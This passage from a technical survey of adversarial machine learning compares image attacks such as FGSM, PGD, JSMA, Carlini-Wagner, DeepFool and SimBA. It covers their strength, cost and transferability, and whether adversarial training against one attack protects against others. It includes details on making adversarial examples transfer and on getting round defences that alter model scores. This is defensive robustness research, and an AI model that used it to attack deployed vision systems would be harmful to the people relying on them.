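They tested the detector on images altered by FGSM, Auto-PGD (AutoAttack's version of PGD) and RP2, an attack that changes only the surface of the sign. The first figure in each cell below is mAP50, a standard measure of detection accuracy, and the second is recall, the share of stop signs the detector found. The last column shows results from the same kind of training on images altered by random noise.

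| Test images | No defence | Contrastive training on SimBA | Contrastive training on random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.65% / 61.04% | 75.98% / 52.11% | 78.11% / 59.16% |
| Auto-PGD | 95.09% / 89.34% | 92.50% / 81.67% | 96.24% / 95.17% |
| RP2 | 88.97% / 83.77% | 92.41% / 84.90% | 92.22% / 79.31% |

After training on SimBA examples, the detector had a higher mAP50 on FGSM images but found fewer of the stop signs. Both figures fell on Auto-PGD images, and RP2 images were the only ones on which both improved. Training on random noise worked better against FGSM and Auto-PGD, so there is no sign that the way SimBA chooses its changes was especially useful.

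Even a clear improvement would have been weak evidence about adversarial training. A contrastive loss doesn't teach the network the correct labels of altered images, and Chen and colleagues left SimBA out of their separate adversarial-training experiment. They also trained on a small, fixed set of examples from a single class. The test images were also made in advance, so the scores don't measure how well the detector would withstand new attacks aimed at it.

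### How gradient-trained networks withstand SimBA

A network may resist SimBA without being trained on SimBA examples. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) compared ordinary networks with networks trained on adversarial examples made using gradients, at L-infinity budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table shows their accuracy after a set number of queries per image.

| Network | Training | Unaltered | SimBA, 100 queries | SimBA, 2,500 queries | Square Attack, 2,500 queries |
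|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | Ordinary | 94.78% | 53.04% | 3.95% | 0.09% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | Adversarial | 87.02% | 84.21% | 75.85% | 67.44% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50 | Ordinary | 77.11% | 71.79% | 20.90% | 9.25% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50 | Adversarial | 66.30% | 65.64% | 47.60% | 51.11% |
| ImageNet, ResNeXt-101 | Ordinary | 78.21% | 70.86% | 24.64% | 11.73% |
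| ImageNet, ResNeXt-101 | Adversarial | 63.94% | 59.40% | 57.53% | 51.47% |

Adversarial training strongly protected networks on both datasets against SimBA attacks of 2,500 queries. But after only 100 queries, the ordinary ImageNet networks were still more accurate than the adversarially trained ones, because they had started with higher accuracy.

The protection depends on how the network was trained. Yang and colleagues tested an ImageNet network trained on single-step examples, using the method of Kurakin and colleagues. SimBA fooled it on 98.0% of images with an average of 978 queries, and fooled an ordinary network on 97.8% with an average of 875. Single-step training probably explains much of this lack of protection, but the test also used a different norm from the training. The test allowed changes with an L2 length of up to 16.37, which is about the length produced by moving every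 feature by 8/255, and SimBA could concentrate that change in fewer features.

Resisting SimBA is also weak evidence that a network resists other attacks. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) tested SimBA on ImageNet networks at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Within 10,000 iterations, SimBA fooled an ordinary ResNet-18 on 85% of images and a ResNet-50 on 43%. On adversarially trained versions of these networks, its success rate was 22% to 28%, while Square Attack's was 56% to 70%. Many images on which SimBA failed therefore had adversarial examples within the same budget. A network trained on SimBA could learn to resist SimBA's limited search without becoming robust, as happened with FGSM and PGD₀.

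If score-based attacks are the only concern, a defender can change the scores instead of retraining the network. "Adversarial Attack on Attackers" adjusts the logits so that changes that move an image closer to a wrong label appear to move it further away, without changing the predicted label. With this defence, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 83.36% accuracy after 2,500 SimBA queries, more than the adversarially trained network, and lost no accuracy on unaltered images.

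Newer methods take the same approach. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply the logits by a random number. They give the computation and lost accuracy of adversarial training as reasons to avoid it. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, alter the probabilities so that an attacker who estimates the gradient gets a misleading direction.

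These defences hide adversarial examples without removing them. Dashtbani and colleagues weakened one version of the 2022 defence with an attack that reverses its search direction whenever it stops making progress. They acknowledge that their own method doesn't stop attackers who use only the predicted label. Adversarial training changes the network's decisions, so it can also protect against those attackers and against anyone who obtains the network's gradients.

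## How the six attacks compare in strength, cost and transfer between networks

An attack can be the strongest of the six in one norm and the weakest in another, as the small classifier f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.4 shows. The table gives the change each attack makes to the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to bring f from 0.6 to the boundary at 0. SimBA, with steps of 0.11, ends slightly past the boundary.

| Attack | Change to (x₁, x₂, x₃) | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
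|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | 3 | 0.173 | 0.1 |
| BIM | (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | 3 | 0.173 | 0.1 |
| JSMA | (−0.2, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | (−0.129, +0.086, −0.043) | 3 | 0.160 | 0.129 |
| DeepFool, L2 | (−0.129, +0.086, −0.043) | 3 | 0.160 | 0.129 |
| SimBA | (−0.11, +0.11, −0.11) | 3 | 0.191 | 0.11 |

JSMA makes the smallest perturbations in L0 and the largest in L2 and L-infinity. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool make the smallest in L2, and FGSM and BIM make the smallest in L-infinity.

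With more features, the differences can be much larger. On a linear classifier with n features and coefficients w, the FGSM perturbation that reaches the boundary is longer than the shortest possible one by a factor of

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\|w\|_2}{\|w\|_1}$$

in the L2 norm, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. The factor is 1.08 for f. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 features, it is 1 if all the coefficients have the same size, and about 55 if a single feature has almost all the influence.

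An average over several norms therefore means very little. DEEPSEC, a platform that Ling and colleagues published in 2019 to compare 16 attacks and 13 defences, reported such averages. Carlini (2019) showed in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* that they describe an attacker who picks a norm at random, with a 50% chance of L-infinity, 45% of L2 and 5% of L0, and then a random attack within that norm.

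Carlini also found that DEEPSEC's versions of the attacks were too weak. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, its FGSM had a success rate of 30.4%, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same network. JSMA's success rate rose from 76% to 95% with the implementation in CleverHans, an established attack library. The success rate of DEEPSEC's FGSM also varied by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points over 16 runs, which is larger than many of the differences between attacks.

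### Comparisons within one norm

When Carlini and Wagner introduced their attack in 2016, they compared each version with earlier attacks in the same norm. In L0 and L2, the new attack's perturbations were two to ten times smaller than those of earlier attacks, including JSMA and DeepFool. In L-infinity, the perturbations were about the same size, but the new attack succeeded more often. The comparison set no limit on computation, and Carlini-Wagner used far more than the earlier attacks.

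Dong and colleagues ran FGSM, BIM and the L-infinity version of DeepFool on the same CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows the networks' accuracy under each attack at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Network | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-56 | 21.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-trained, from Mądry and colleagues | 56.0% | 48.3% | 56.5% |
| TRADES | 60.9% | 56.8% | 60.6% |

DeepFool was much stronger than FGSM on the ordinary network but no stronger on the two adversarially trained ones. A likely reason is that adversarial training makes a network more linear, and on a linear classifier the L-infinity version of DeepFool produces the same perturbation as FGSM. BIM still did better than both, so the trained networks weren't completely linear. On the PGD-trained network, BIM needed a median perturbation of 0.030, compared with 0.039 for FGSM and 0.040 for DeepFool.

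### AttackBench and equal computation

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks. Each attack could use at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. For fixed-budget attacks such as FGSM and BIM, the study searched for the smallest perturbation budget that fooled the network. It doubled or halved the budget until it had both a success and a failure, then narrowed the gap between them.

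They scored each attack by how close it came to the best result that any of the attacks found on each image. Let ρ be the network's accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ the budget at which the combined best attack fools the network on every image. If A is the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the same area for the combined best attack, the score is

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A^*}$$

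Suppose a network classifies two images correctly, and the smallest known perturbations that fool it have sizes 1 and 3. Then ε₀ is 3 and A* is 2, the average of the two sizes. An attack that needs perturbations of 2 and 3 has an area of 2.5, so its score is (3 − 2.5)/(3 − 2), or 50%. An attack that always matches the best known perturbation scores 100%.

The table shows results for two CIFAR-10 networks, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 and an adversarially trained network from 2023. Success rates and passes are for the ordinary network. DDN is the faster L2 attack by Rony and colleagues.

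| Norm | Attack | Success at any size | Score, ordinary network | Score, adversarially trained network | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | FGSM | 98.6% | 45.5% | 35.9% | 60 |
| L2 | BIM | 100% | 97.4% | 95.3% | 1,990 |
| L2 | DeepFool | 100% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 161 |
| L2 | Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 95.8% | 94.4% | 1,560 |
| L2 | DDN | 100% | 98.0% | 96.6% | 2,000 |
| L-infinity | FGSM | 99.8% | 56.2% | 60.3% | 60 |
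| L-infinity | BIM | 100% | 98.4% | 98.0% | 1,990 |
| L-infinity | DeepFool | 100% | 67.0% | 59.7% | 95 |
| L-infinity | Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 61.0% | 94.9% | 1,514 |

The scores separate the attacks clearly, but the success rates hardly do, because almost any attack succeeds if its perturbations can be large enough. BIM found slightly smaller L2 perturbations than Carlini-Wagner, even though Carlini-Wagner is designed to minimise them and BIM is designed to raise the loss within a fixed budget. The limit of 2,000 passes probably held Carlini-Wagner back, since its usual settings allow many times more. But developers also have to limit computation during training, so this comparison is more relevant to training than the 2016 one.

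In L2, DeepFool used about a tenth as many passes as Carlini-Wagner but found noticeably larger perturbations. It stops as soon as the label changes, so it can't use the remaining passes to shorten a poor perturbation. On a network with a defence that masks gradients, DeepFool's success rate was only 0.9% in both L2 and L-infinity, compared with 82.2% and 83.5% for BIM.

The same attack can perform very differently in different software libraries. On the ordinary network, BIM in L2 scored 97.4% in the Foolbox library and 34.2% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). On another CIFAR-10 network, the scores were 95.0% and 0.7%. If a study compares one library's BIM with another library's DeepFool, its results may therefore reflect differences in the code more than differences between the attacks.

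Zarras (2025), in *Testing the limits*, used ART to attack five small and medium-sized networks with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. On MNIST, DeepFool lowered accuracy by an average of 89 percentage points, FGSM by 35, PGD by 28 and Carlini-Wagner by 24. DeepFool's larger effect may be due partly to its perturbations, which had no size limit and which Zarras notes were easier to see.

Carlini-Wagner had no size limit either, yet it lowered the VGG11 network's accuracy by only two points. On a fully connected network, PGD did less than half as much damage as FGSM. Results like these on ordinary networks usually mean the attacks had unsuitable settings. Zarras used fixed settings for every network and acknowledges that tuning could have made some attacks stronger, so this ranking is weak evidence of how strong the attacks can be.

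AttackBench reports no results for JSMA, and it covers only gradient-based attacks, which excludes SimBA. The earlier comparisons with CornerSearch and Square Attack suggest that JSMA and SimBA are weak for their type. The best L0 attack in AttackBench was σ-zero, which replaces the count of changed features with a smooth approximation. It scored 98.4% on the CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 66.7% for PGD₀, the L0 version of PGD.

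### What one training example costs

The AttackBench counts for FGSM and BIM include the search for the smallest budget. In training, the developer sets the budget in advance, so both attacks need far fewer passes. The table estimates the computation needed to make one adversarial example from an image in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. It leaves out the weight update that follows.

| Attack | Assumption | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total |
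|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| BIM | Ten steps | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| DeepFool | Average on an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| JSMA | 50 features changed in pairs, two backward passes per pair | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| DDN | 100 steps | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| SimBA | Average for a targeted attack on a ResNet-50 | 322 | 0 | 322 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Nine values of c, average with early stopping | 36,009 | 36,009 | 72,018 |

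DeepFool needs more backward than forward passes because each step computes a separate gradient for every class. Cinà and colleagues measured the figures in the table using the original code. On the adversarially trained network, the average fell to three forward and 19 backward passes.

These counts are only a rough guide to training time:

- JSMA's total leaves out its search over pairs of features, which can take longer than the passes themselves.
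- SimBA uses only forward passes, which take less computation than backward ones.
- DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner take a different number of steps on each image. Unless the code removes finished images from the batch, every image has to wait for the slowest.

How the code handles batches can affect running time as much as the number of passes does. In AttackBench, Foolbox's BIM and another library's PGD each used 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes per image on the ordinary network, but BIM took 692 seconds and PGD took 261. When run on one image at a time, the two attacks took almost exactly the same time. The difference probably comes from the budget search, because only the second library could give each image in a batch its own budget. Ordinary adversarial training avoids this delay because it uses the same budget for every image.

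### Why larger perturbations transfer more often

Adversarial examples transfer because networks trained for the same task tend to respond to similar changes in the input. In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020) trained networks on differently shifted, flipped and rotated versions of the same images. PGD examples made on one of these networks fooled the others 59.71% of the time on average.

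How often an attack's examples transfer depends partly on how far they go past the boundary. Suppose that a second classifier for the same task computes

g(x) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ + 0.6

At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), g is 0.6, the same as f, and the label is again correct. The table shows the results when an attacker makes the examples using only f. An example transfers if g falls below 0.

| Attack on f | L2 length | f | g | Transfers? |
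|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, with its 2% overshoot | 0.164 | −0.012 | 0.032 | No |
| JSMA, lowering x₁ by 0.21 | 0.210 | −0.030 | 0.180 | No |
| FGSM, budget 0.12 | 0.208 | −0.120 | −0.120 | Yes |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0.3 | 0.241 | −0.300 | −0.236 | Yes |
| DeepFool, lengthened to match FGSM | 0.208 | −0.178 | −0.122 | Yes |

The DeepFool example only just crosses f's decision boundary, so a slightly different boundary can make it fail on g. The FGSM example goes further past the boundary. When the two perturbations have the same length, the DeepFool example transfers just as well, so FGSM's advantage here comes entirely from its larger perturbation. This difference in size is a common problem when comparing fixed-budget attacks with minimal-perturbation attacks.

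Transfer depends on which features a perturbation changes as well as on its size. The JSMA perturbation is slightly longer than the FGSM one but lowers g much less, because it changes only x₁, which has less influence on g than on f. When a perturbation is spread over many features, its transfer depends less on whether two networks rely on the same few.

Raising κ makes Carlini-Wagner examples more likely to transfer. On the two small classifiers, κ = 0.05 would be enough for transfer. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the success rate on a second network rose steadily as κ went from 0 to about 20, where almost every example transferred. Higher values also make the perturbation larger, so transfer rates for Carlini-Wagner need to be reported with both κ and the perturbation size.

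### Single-step and iterative examples

Kurakin and colleagues compared transfer between ImageNet networks, with every attack limited to changing each pixel by at most 16/255. FGSM examples transferred most often. Examples made by taking many steps towards the least likely class transferred least, although that attack was the best at fooling the network it was run on. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks may overfit to a particular network, following details of its loss that other networks don't share. A single step uses only the gradient at the original image, which may be more similar across networks.

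Attacks with the same L-infinity budget can produce perturbations of different L2 lengths. FGSM moves every feature by the full budget, which gives the longest L2 perturbation that the budget allows. An iterative attack may move a feature up and then down again, so its perturbation is often shorter.

Kurakin and colleagues also counted only examples that had fooled the first network, which can favour a weak attack. Carlini describes this problem in DEEPSEC, which made examples on an undefended network and tested them on a PGD-trained one. A single step towards the least likely class had a success rate of 39% on the PGD-trained network, compared with 16.3% for the iterative version. But the single-step attack had fooled the undefended network on only 134 of 1,000 images, while the iterative attack had fooled it on all 1,000. The PGD-trained network therefore misclassified about 52 single-step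 examples and 163 iterative ones.

On CIFAR-10, iterative examples have sometimes transferred better than single-step ones. Dong and colleagues made FGSM and BIM examples on a TRADES network and tested them on seven other models, including several defences. At 8/255, all seven were between 0.8 and 3.9 percentage points less accurate on the BIM examples than on the FGSM examples. The loss of an adversarially trained network curves less than that of a normally trained one, which may give BIM fewer network-specific details to overfit.

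In ImageNet tests by Dong and colleagues, which used an ordinary network to make the examples, two variants of BIM transferred better than both FGSM and plain BIM. One adds momentum, so each step also continues in the direction of earlier ones. The other computes gradients on randomly resized and padded images. Both changes make the attack depend less on the exact gradient at one point. Dong and colleagues suggest that these changes help more on ImageNet because its larger images make it easier for BIM to overfit.

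Mądry and colleagues tested their wide PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples made using two other networks with the same architecture, one with the same PGD training and one with ordinary training. The table shows the target network's accuracy on these examples. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%.

| Where the examples came from | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss, 30 steps |
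|---|---|---|---|
| The target network itself | 56.1% | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| A second PGD-trained network | 67.0% | 64.2% | 78.7% |
| An ordinary network | 85.6% | 86.0% | Not reported |

PGD examples transferred slightly better than FGSM examples between the two PGD-trained networks. PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss lowered accuracy the most when run directly on the target, but its examples transferred worst. Transfer depended more on the source network than on the choice between FGSM and PGD, since examples from the ordinary network barely lowered accuracy.

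Transferred examples can also hide large differences in robustness. In tests by Dong and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 had 70.3% accuracy on BIM examples transferred from the TRADES network, and the PGD-trained network had 70.2%. When BIM attacked each network directly, accuracy was 0.0% for the ordinary network and 48.3% for the PGD-trained one. A developer who tested both networks only on the transferred examples could wrongly conclude that PGD training had not improved robustness.

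Liao and colleagues found a larger gap between PGD and the minimal-perturbation attacks. They made adversarial examples on one member of an ensemble and tested them on the whole ensemble. PGD lowered the ensemble's accuracy to 32.64% on average, while Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool lowered it only slightly. When they combined perturbations computed on all the members, accuracy fell to about 70% with Carlini-Wagner and about 20% with DeepFool. DeepFool can therefore be effective against several networks at once if the attacker has access to all of them.

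### Training on examples from other networks

Transfer can also help a defender avoid the gradient masking that FGSM training can cause. Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2017 that ImageNet networks trained on their own single-step examples remained vulnerable to examples made on undefended networks. They proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy:

1. Train several ordinary networks and keep their weights fixed.
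2. For each new batch, choose either one of these networks or the network now in training.
3. Make single-step adversarial examples on the chosen network.
4. Update the network in training on those examples, with their correct labels.

The examples from the fixed networks don't depend on the weights of the network being trained, so that network can't make them easier by changing the shape of its loss surface. It can lower its loss on them only by classifying them correctly.

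This independence also limits what the network can learn. A fixed network always gives the same FGSM perturbation for the same image and budget, so its examples are much like stored ones. Using several networks and randomly cropping the images adds variety, but only examples made on the network being trained can reflect its current weaknesses.

Ensemble adversarial training was designed mainly to defend against transfer attacks, and at first it did so well. One of the team's networks won the first round of a 2017 competition for defences, but later attacks that transferred better reduced the accuracy of these networks. When the attacker has the network's gradients, PGD training seems to protect better. Of the eight ImageNet models that Dong and colleagues attacked directly, a PGD-trained network was the most robust, ahead of an ensemble-trained one. The ensemble-trained network was more accurate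 on unaltered images (73.5% against 64.3%), though the two also had different architectures.

Making a single-step example takes no more computation on another network of the same size than on the network in training, but the developer has to train the other networks first and keep them in memory. Newer single-step methods such as N-FGSM prevent the collapse in many settings without extra networks, so ensemble adversarial training is now probably most useful to a defender who expects transferred examples and wants to keep more accuracy on ordinary images.

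## Whether training on one attack protects against the others

Adversarial training is much more useful if its robustness transfers to attacks not used in training, because the defender can't control which attack an adversary will use. Nobody seems to have published the clearest test of this, which would be to train a copy of the same network on each of the six attacks, with equal computation, and then run all six attacks on every copy.

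*Evaluation of Adversarial Training on Different Types of Neural Networks* (2020) uses four of the six attacks (FGSM, BIM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool) and PGD, but on systems that detect network intrusions. For images, the closest match is the comparison in *Attack Agnostic Adversarial Defense via Visual Imperceptible Bound* (Chhabra, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), which trained networks on FGSM, JSMA and DeepFool and tested them on those three and Carlini-Wagner.

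The table combines their comparison with the studies of the individual attacks on image networks. "New" means at least one study ran the test attack on the trained network itself. "Reused" means the test examples came from elsewhere, usually from the network before adversarial training. A dash marks a pair that none of these studies compared.

| Training attack | FGSM | BIM or PGD | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | SimBA |
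|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | New | New | Reused | Reused | New | New |
| BIM or PGD | New | New | – | New | New | New |
| JSMA | Reused | – | New | Reused | Reused | – |
| Carlini-Wagner | – | – | – | New | – | – |
| DeepFool | Reused | – | Reused | Reused | New | – |
| SimBA | Reused | Reused | – | – | – | – |

There is a test on the trained network for only 12 of the 36 pairs of training attack and test attack, and nine of those involve training on FGSM, BIM or PGD. The two results in the SimBA row come from a stop-sign detector that Chen and colleagues trained with a contrastive loss, so they don't concern ordinary adversarial training.

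### What a norm guarantees

A network that is perfectly robust to perturbations up to a given size in some norm is protected against every attack limited to that size in that norm. Real networks are not perfectly robust, but training on an attack that searches the allowed perturbations thoroughly leaves fewer adversarial examples for other attacks to find, while training on one that searches poorly, such as FGSM, may leave many. Training on a stronger attack should therefore protect against weaker ones better than training on a weaker attack protects against stronger ones.

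Between norms, the guarantee is much smaller. For an input with n features,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

On CIFAR-10, perfect robustness at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 would guarantee robustness only to L2 perturbations of up to 8/255, about a sixteenth of the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Perfect robustness at that L2 budget would guarantee robustness to L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. JSMA can change a single feature from 0 to 1, a perturbation of size 1 in both norms, so neither guarantee covers it.

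Training in one norm can even lower robustness in another. Consider two classifiers that both give 0.6 at the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5):

a(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 0.9

b(x) = 2x₁ − 0.4

An L-infinity attack with budget ε lowers a by 3ε and b by 2ε, so it reaches the boundary with a budget of 0.2 for a and 0.3 for b. An attacker who may change only one feature can defeat b by lowering x₁ by just over 0.3, but can't defeat a, because lowering one feature by its full 0.5 still leaves a at 0.1. Training against L-infinity attacks therefore favours b, which relies on one feature, and training against sparse attacks favours a, which relies on three.

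Networks often do better than these guarantees, and training in either the L2 or the L-infinity norm has given considerable protection in the other. The CIFAR-10 networks trained on L2 examples from DDN and SuperDeepFool kept 30% to 38% accuracy at the usual L-infinity budget, and the L-infinity-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 56% at the usual L2 budget.

### Thirty-two attacks on ImageNet

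In an early systematic study, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, compared 32 attacks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The attacks were of five types, each at six or seven sizes:

- L-infinity and L2 attacks, both using PGD;
- an L1 attack, which limits the sum of the absolute changes;
- a JPEG attack, which alters the wave patterns that JPEG compression uses to describe an image;
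- an elastic attack, which moves pixels around smoothly, as if the picture were printed on rubber.

The study trained ResNet-50 networks against the attacks and ran every attack on every trained network. Most attacks took ten steps in training and 50 in testing. The test examples were generated anew against the finished networks, so the results are much more reliable than results from reused examples.

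L2 training transferred better than L-infinity training. It gave slightly lower accuracy against L-infinity attacks but higher accuracy against the other four types. This held at every perturbation size for which L-infinity training was useful, and Kang and colleagues conclude that L2 may be the better norm for training.

The sizes they compared probably explain part of this result. On a pixel scale from 0 to 255, they paired L-infinity budgets of 1 to 16 with L2 budgets of 300 to 4,800. Their photographs have 150,528 features, so an L2 budget of 4,800 lets an attack change every feature by about 12 at once. That budget therefore includes every L-infinity perturbation of up to 12/255, as well as much larger changes to a few features. The usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10 includes every L-infinity perturbation only up to 2.3/255, so L2 training at that budget may transfer less well.

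Training on elastic attacks transferred poorly. At the larger sizes, it raised accuracy against large elastic attacks but lowered accuracy against all the other types. A test at a single size could have missed this, and a biased choice of sizes can make one type of attack look stronger than another. Kang and colleagues therefore recommend testing a range of sizes for each type. Training at the smallest size should hardly affect accuracy on unaltered images. Attacks at the largest size should either greatly lower accuracy even after adversarial training or change images enough to confuse people.

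### From stronger attacks to weaker ones

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) allows a comparison of how well training on FGSM protects against PGD, and vice versa. The study trained five types of detector from scratch to judge whether a face is real or AI-generated, with adversarial examples making up 20% of the training images. It used FGSM, four-step PGD and FPBA, an attack that also alters an image's frequencies, all with an L-infinity budget of 9/255.

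The table gives each attack's success rate, averaged over the five detectors. The test examples came from detectors of the same type without adversarial training.

| Training | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| PGD | 0.1% | 31.1% | 29.5% |
| FGSM | 50.6% | 0.4% | 43.4% |
| FPBA | 52.3% | 32.1% | 1.4% |
| All three | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

PGD training removed 57% of FGSM's successes, while FGSM training removed 49% of PGD's. Measured in percentage points, FGSM training produced the larger drop, 49 points against 41, because PGD started with a higher success rate. PGD training still left the detectors better protected. No attack in the table succeeded more than about 31% of the time after PGD training, whereas PGD succeeded about half the time after FGSM training.

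SRM, a detector that looks for high-frequency noise left by forgery, is a clear exception to the averages. FGSM training reduced PGD's success rate on SRM to 7.9%, while PGD training left FGSM's at 40.2%. So although training on a stronger attack tends to protect against weaker ones, it can fail to do so on a particular network.

Driving models show a similar tendency. Chen and colleagues retrained Supercombo, which the driver-assistance system OpenPilot uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead, on sets of 9,600 altered video frames. For cars within 20 metres, training on Auto-PGD reduced the average error under FGSM by 84%, from 18.34 to 2.92 metres, while training on FGSM reduced the error under Auto-PGD by only 51%, from 34.45 to 16.83 metres. But the strength of the training attack doesn't alone determine how well it protects against others, since training on random noise, the weakest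 attack in the experiment, reduced the error under Auto-PGD to 7.43 metres.

*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) reports that PGD training protects better than FGSM training against FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. In the 2017 experiments on CIFAR-10, however, the wide FGSM-trained network resisted FGSM far better than the PGD-trained one did, although PGD completely defeated the FGSM-trained network.

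### When reused examples exaggerate the protection

The FGSM-trained deepfake detectors resisted about half of the PGD examples, while the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network resisted none. A likely reason is that the deepfake study made its PGD examples on undefended detectors. An attacker who ran PGD on the trained detectors could look for weaknesses specific to those detectors.

The same problem affects the comparison by Chhabra and colleagues. They made the training examples on an ordinary VGG16 network for CIFAR-10, then continued training that network on those examples. The test examples apparently came from the original network too. The table shows accuracy on these test examples and includes their own method, which trains on images with random noise and uses no attack.

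| Training | DeepFool | FGSM, 2/255 | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.67% | 55.91% | 1.14% | 12.10% |
| DeepFool | 82.50% | 81.53% | 74.27% | 84.01% |
| FGSM, 2/255 | 83.06% | 82.54% | 73.51% | 81.87% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 79.02% | 79.53% | 73.19% | 79.80% |
| JSMA | 81.09% | 80.10% | 75.63% | 79.70% |
| Random noise | 85.94% | 83.53% | 73.01% | 86.03% |

Robustness transferred almost perfectly between attacks, even between JSMA and attacks that change every pixel, but this seems to be because the test examples were easy to resist. The choice of training attack changed accuracy by less than five percentage points in every column, and training on random noise worked just as well. JSMA, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner normally stop just past the decision boundary, so almost any further training may shift the boundary enough to restore the correct label. The noise-trained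 network did much worse on larger perturbations, with 44.74% accuracy on FGSM examples at 8/255 and 22.80% at 16/255.

These results are therefore weak evidence that JSMA training protects against DeepFool, or vice versa. *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024) compares known and new adversarial examples more directly. After retraining, its network resisted about 90% of the examples already made, but an attacker could still make new ones fairly easily.

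A test can be weak even when the attack runs on the right network. Dang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on seven-step PGD examples and added random noise to every test image before classifying it. They report 83.0% accuracy on DeepFool examples, although their method reached only 77.08% on unaltered images. Their version of DeepFool went past the decision boundary by only a millionth of the perturbation's length, instead of the usual 2%. The noise then moved each image by an L2 distance of about 5.5, eleven times the usual budget, so it could easily carry the image back across the boundary. An attacker who knew about the noise could aim for a point much deeper in the wrong class.

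### How often training makes matters worse

The largest recent comparison is DUMBer, reported in *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci et al., 2025). Its three tasks are telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, the team trained 240 networks, one for every combination of two image sources, three architectures, four class balances and ten training strategies.

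Thirteen attacks tested the networks. Seven were computed attacks, including FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool and Square Attack, and six were simple image changes such as blurring. The computed examples came from 24 ordinarily trained networks per task, so this experiment measures protection against transferred examples. The main measure was the relative fall in an attack's success rate:

$$\text{mitigation} = \frac{\text{success before training} - \text{success after training}}{\text{success before training}}$$

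Adaptive training, which generates examples during training and gradually raises the perturbation budget, did best overall, with a mitigation rate of up to 96.69% on the bike task. Curriculum training also did well. It raises the budget too, but makes its FGSM examples in advance. Training on examples from other architectures did well too. The ranking excludes attacks that had succeeded less than 20% of the time, because small changes in their success rates would have distorted it.

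Adversarial training made the attack more successful in 20.53% of all assessments, with an average relative increase of 35.89% in its success rate. The relative figure overstates the practical harm, because in 72.53% of these cases the attack had succeeded less than 20% of the time before training. For example, a rise from 2% to 3% counts as a 50% increase, although only one more image in a hundred fools the model.

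DeepFool accounted for 24.30% of the failures and Square Attack for 22.39%, compared with 5.96% for FGSM. DeepFool's examples often fail on other networks, so its success rate was probably low from the start. FGSM training accounted for 14.70% of the failures and PGD training for 9.11%, which again favours training on the stronger attack, PGD.

Protection was most reliable when the attacker's network closely matched the defender's. Pairs with the same image source, architecture and class balance made up about 4% of all pairings but only 1.61% of the failures. A developer who tests a defence only on examples from an undefended copy of the same network may therefore overestimate how well it works against examples from other networks.

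DUMBer's ranking may also change when the attacker has access to the trained network. Khamaiseh and colleagues tested a curriculum-trained CIFAR-10 network that kept 78.55% accuracy against FGSM but only 0.14% against AutoAttack. Their curriculum differs from DUMBer's, but the result shows that gradually strengthening the attack during training doesn't by itself make a network robust.

### Training on several attacks at once

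If robustness doesn't transfer reliably, a defender can train on several attacks. In 2019, Tramèr and Dan Boneh proposed two rules for combining them. Let S₁ to Sₖ be the sets of perturbations that the different attacks may use. The average rule lowers the mean of the worst losses in the sets:

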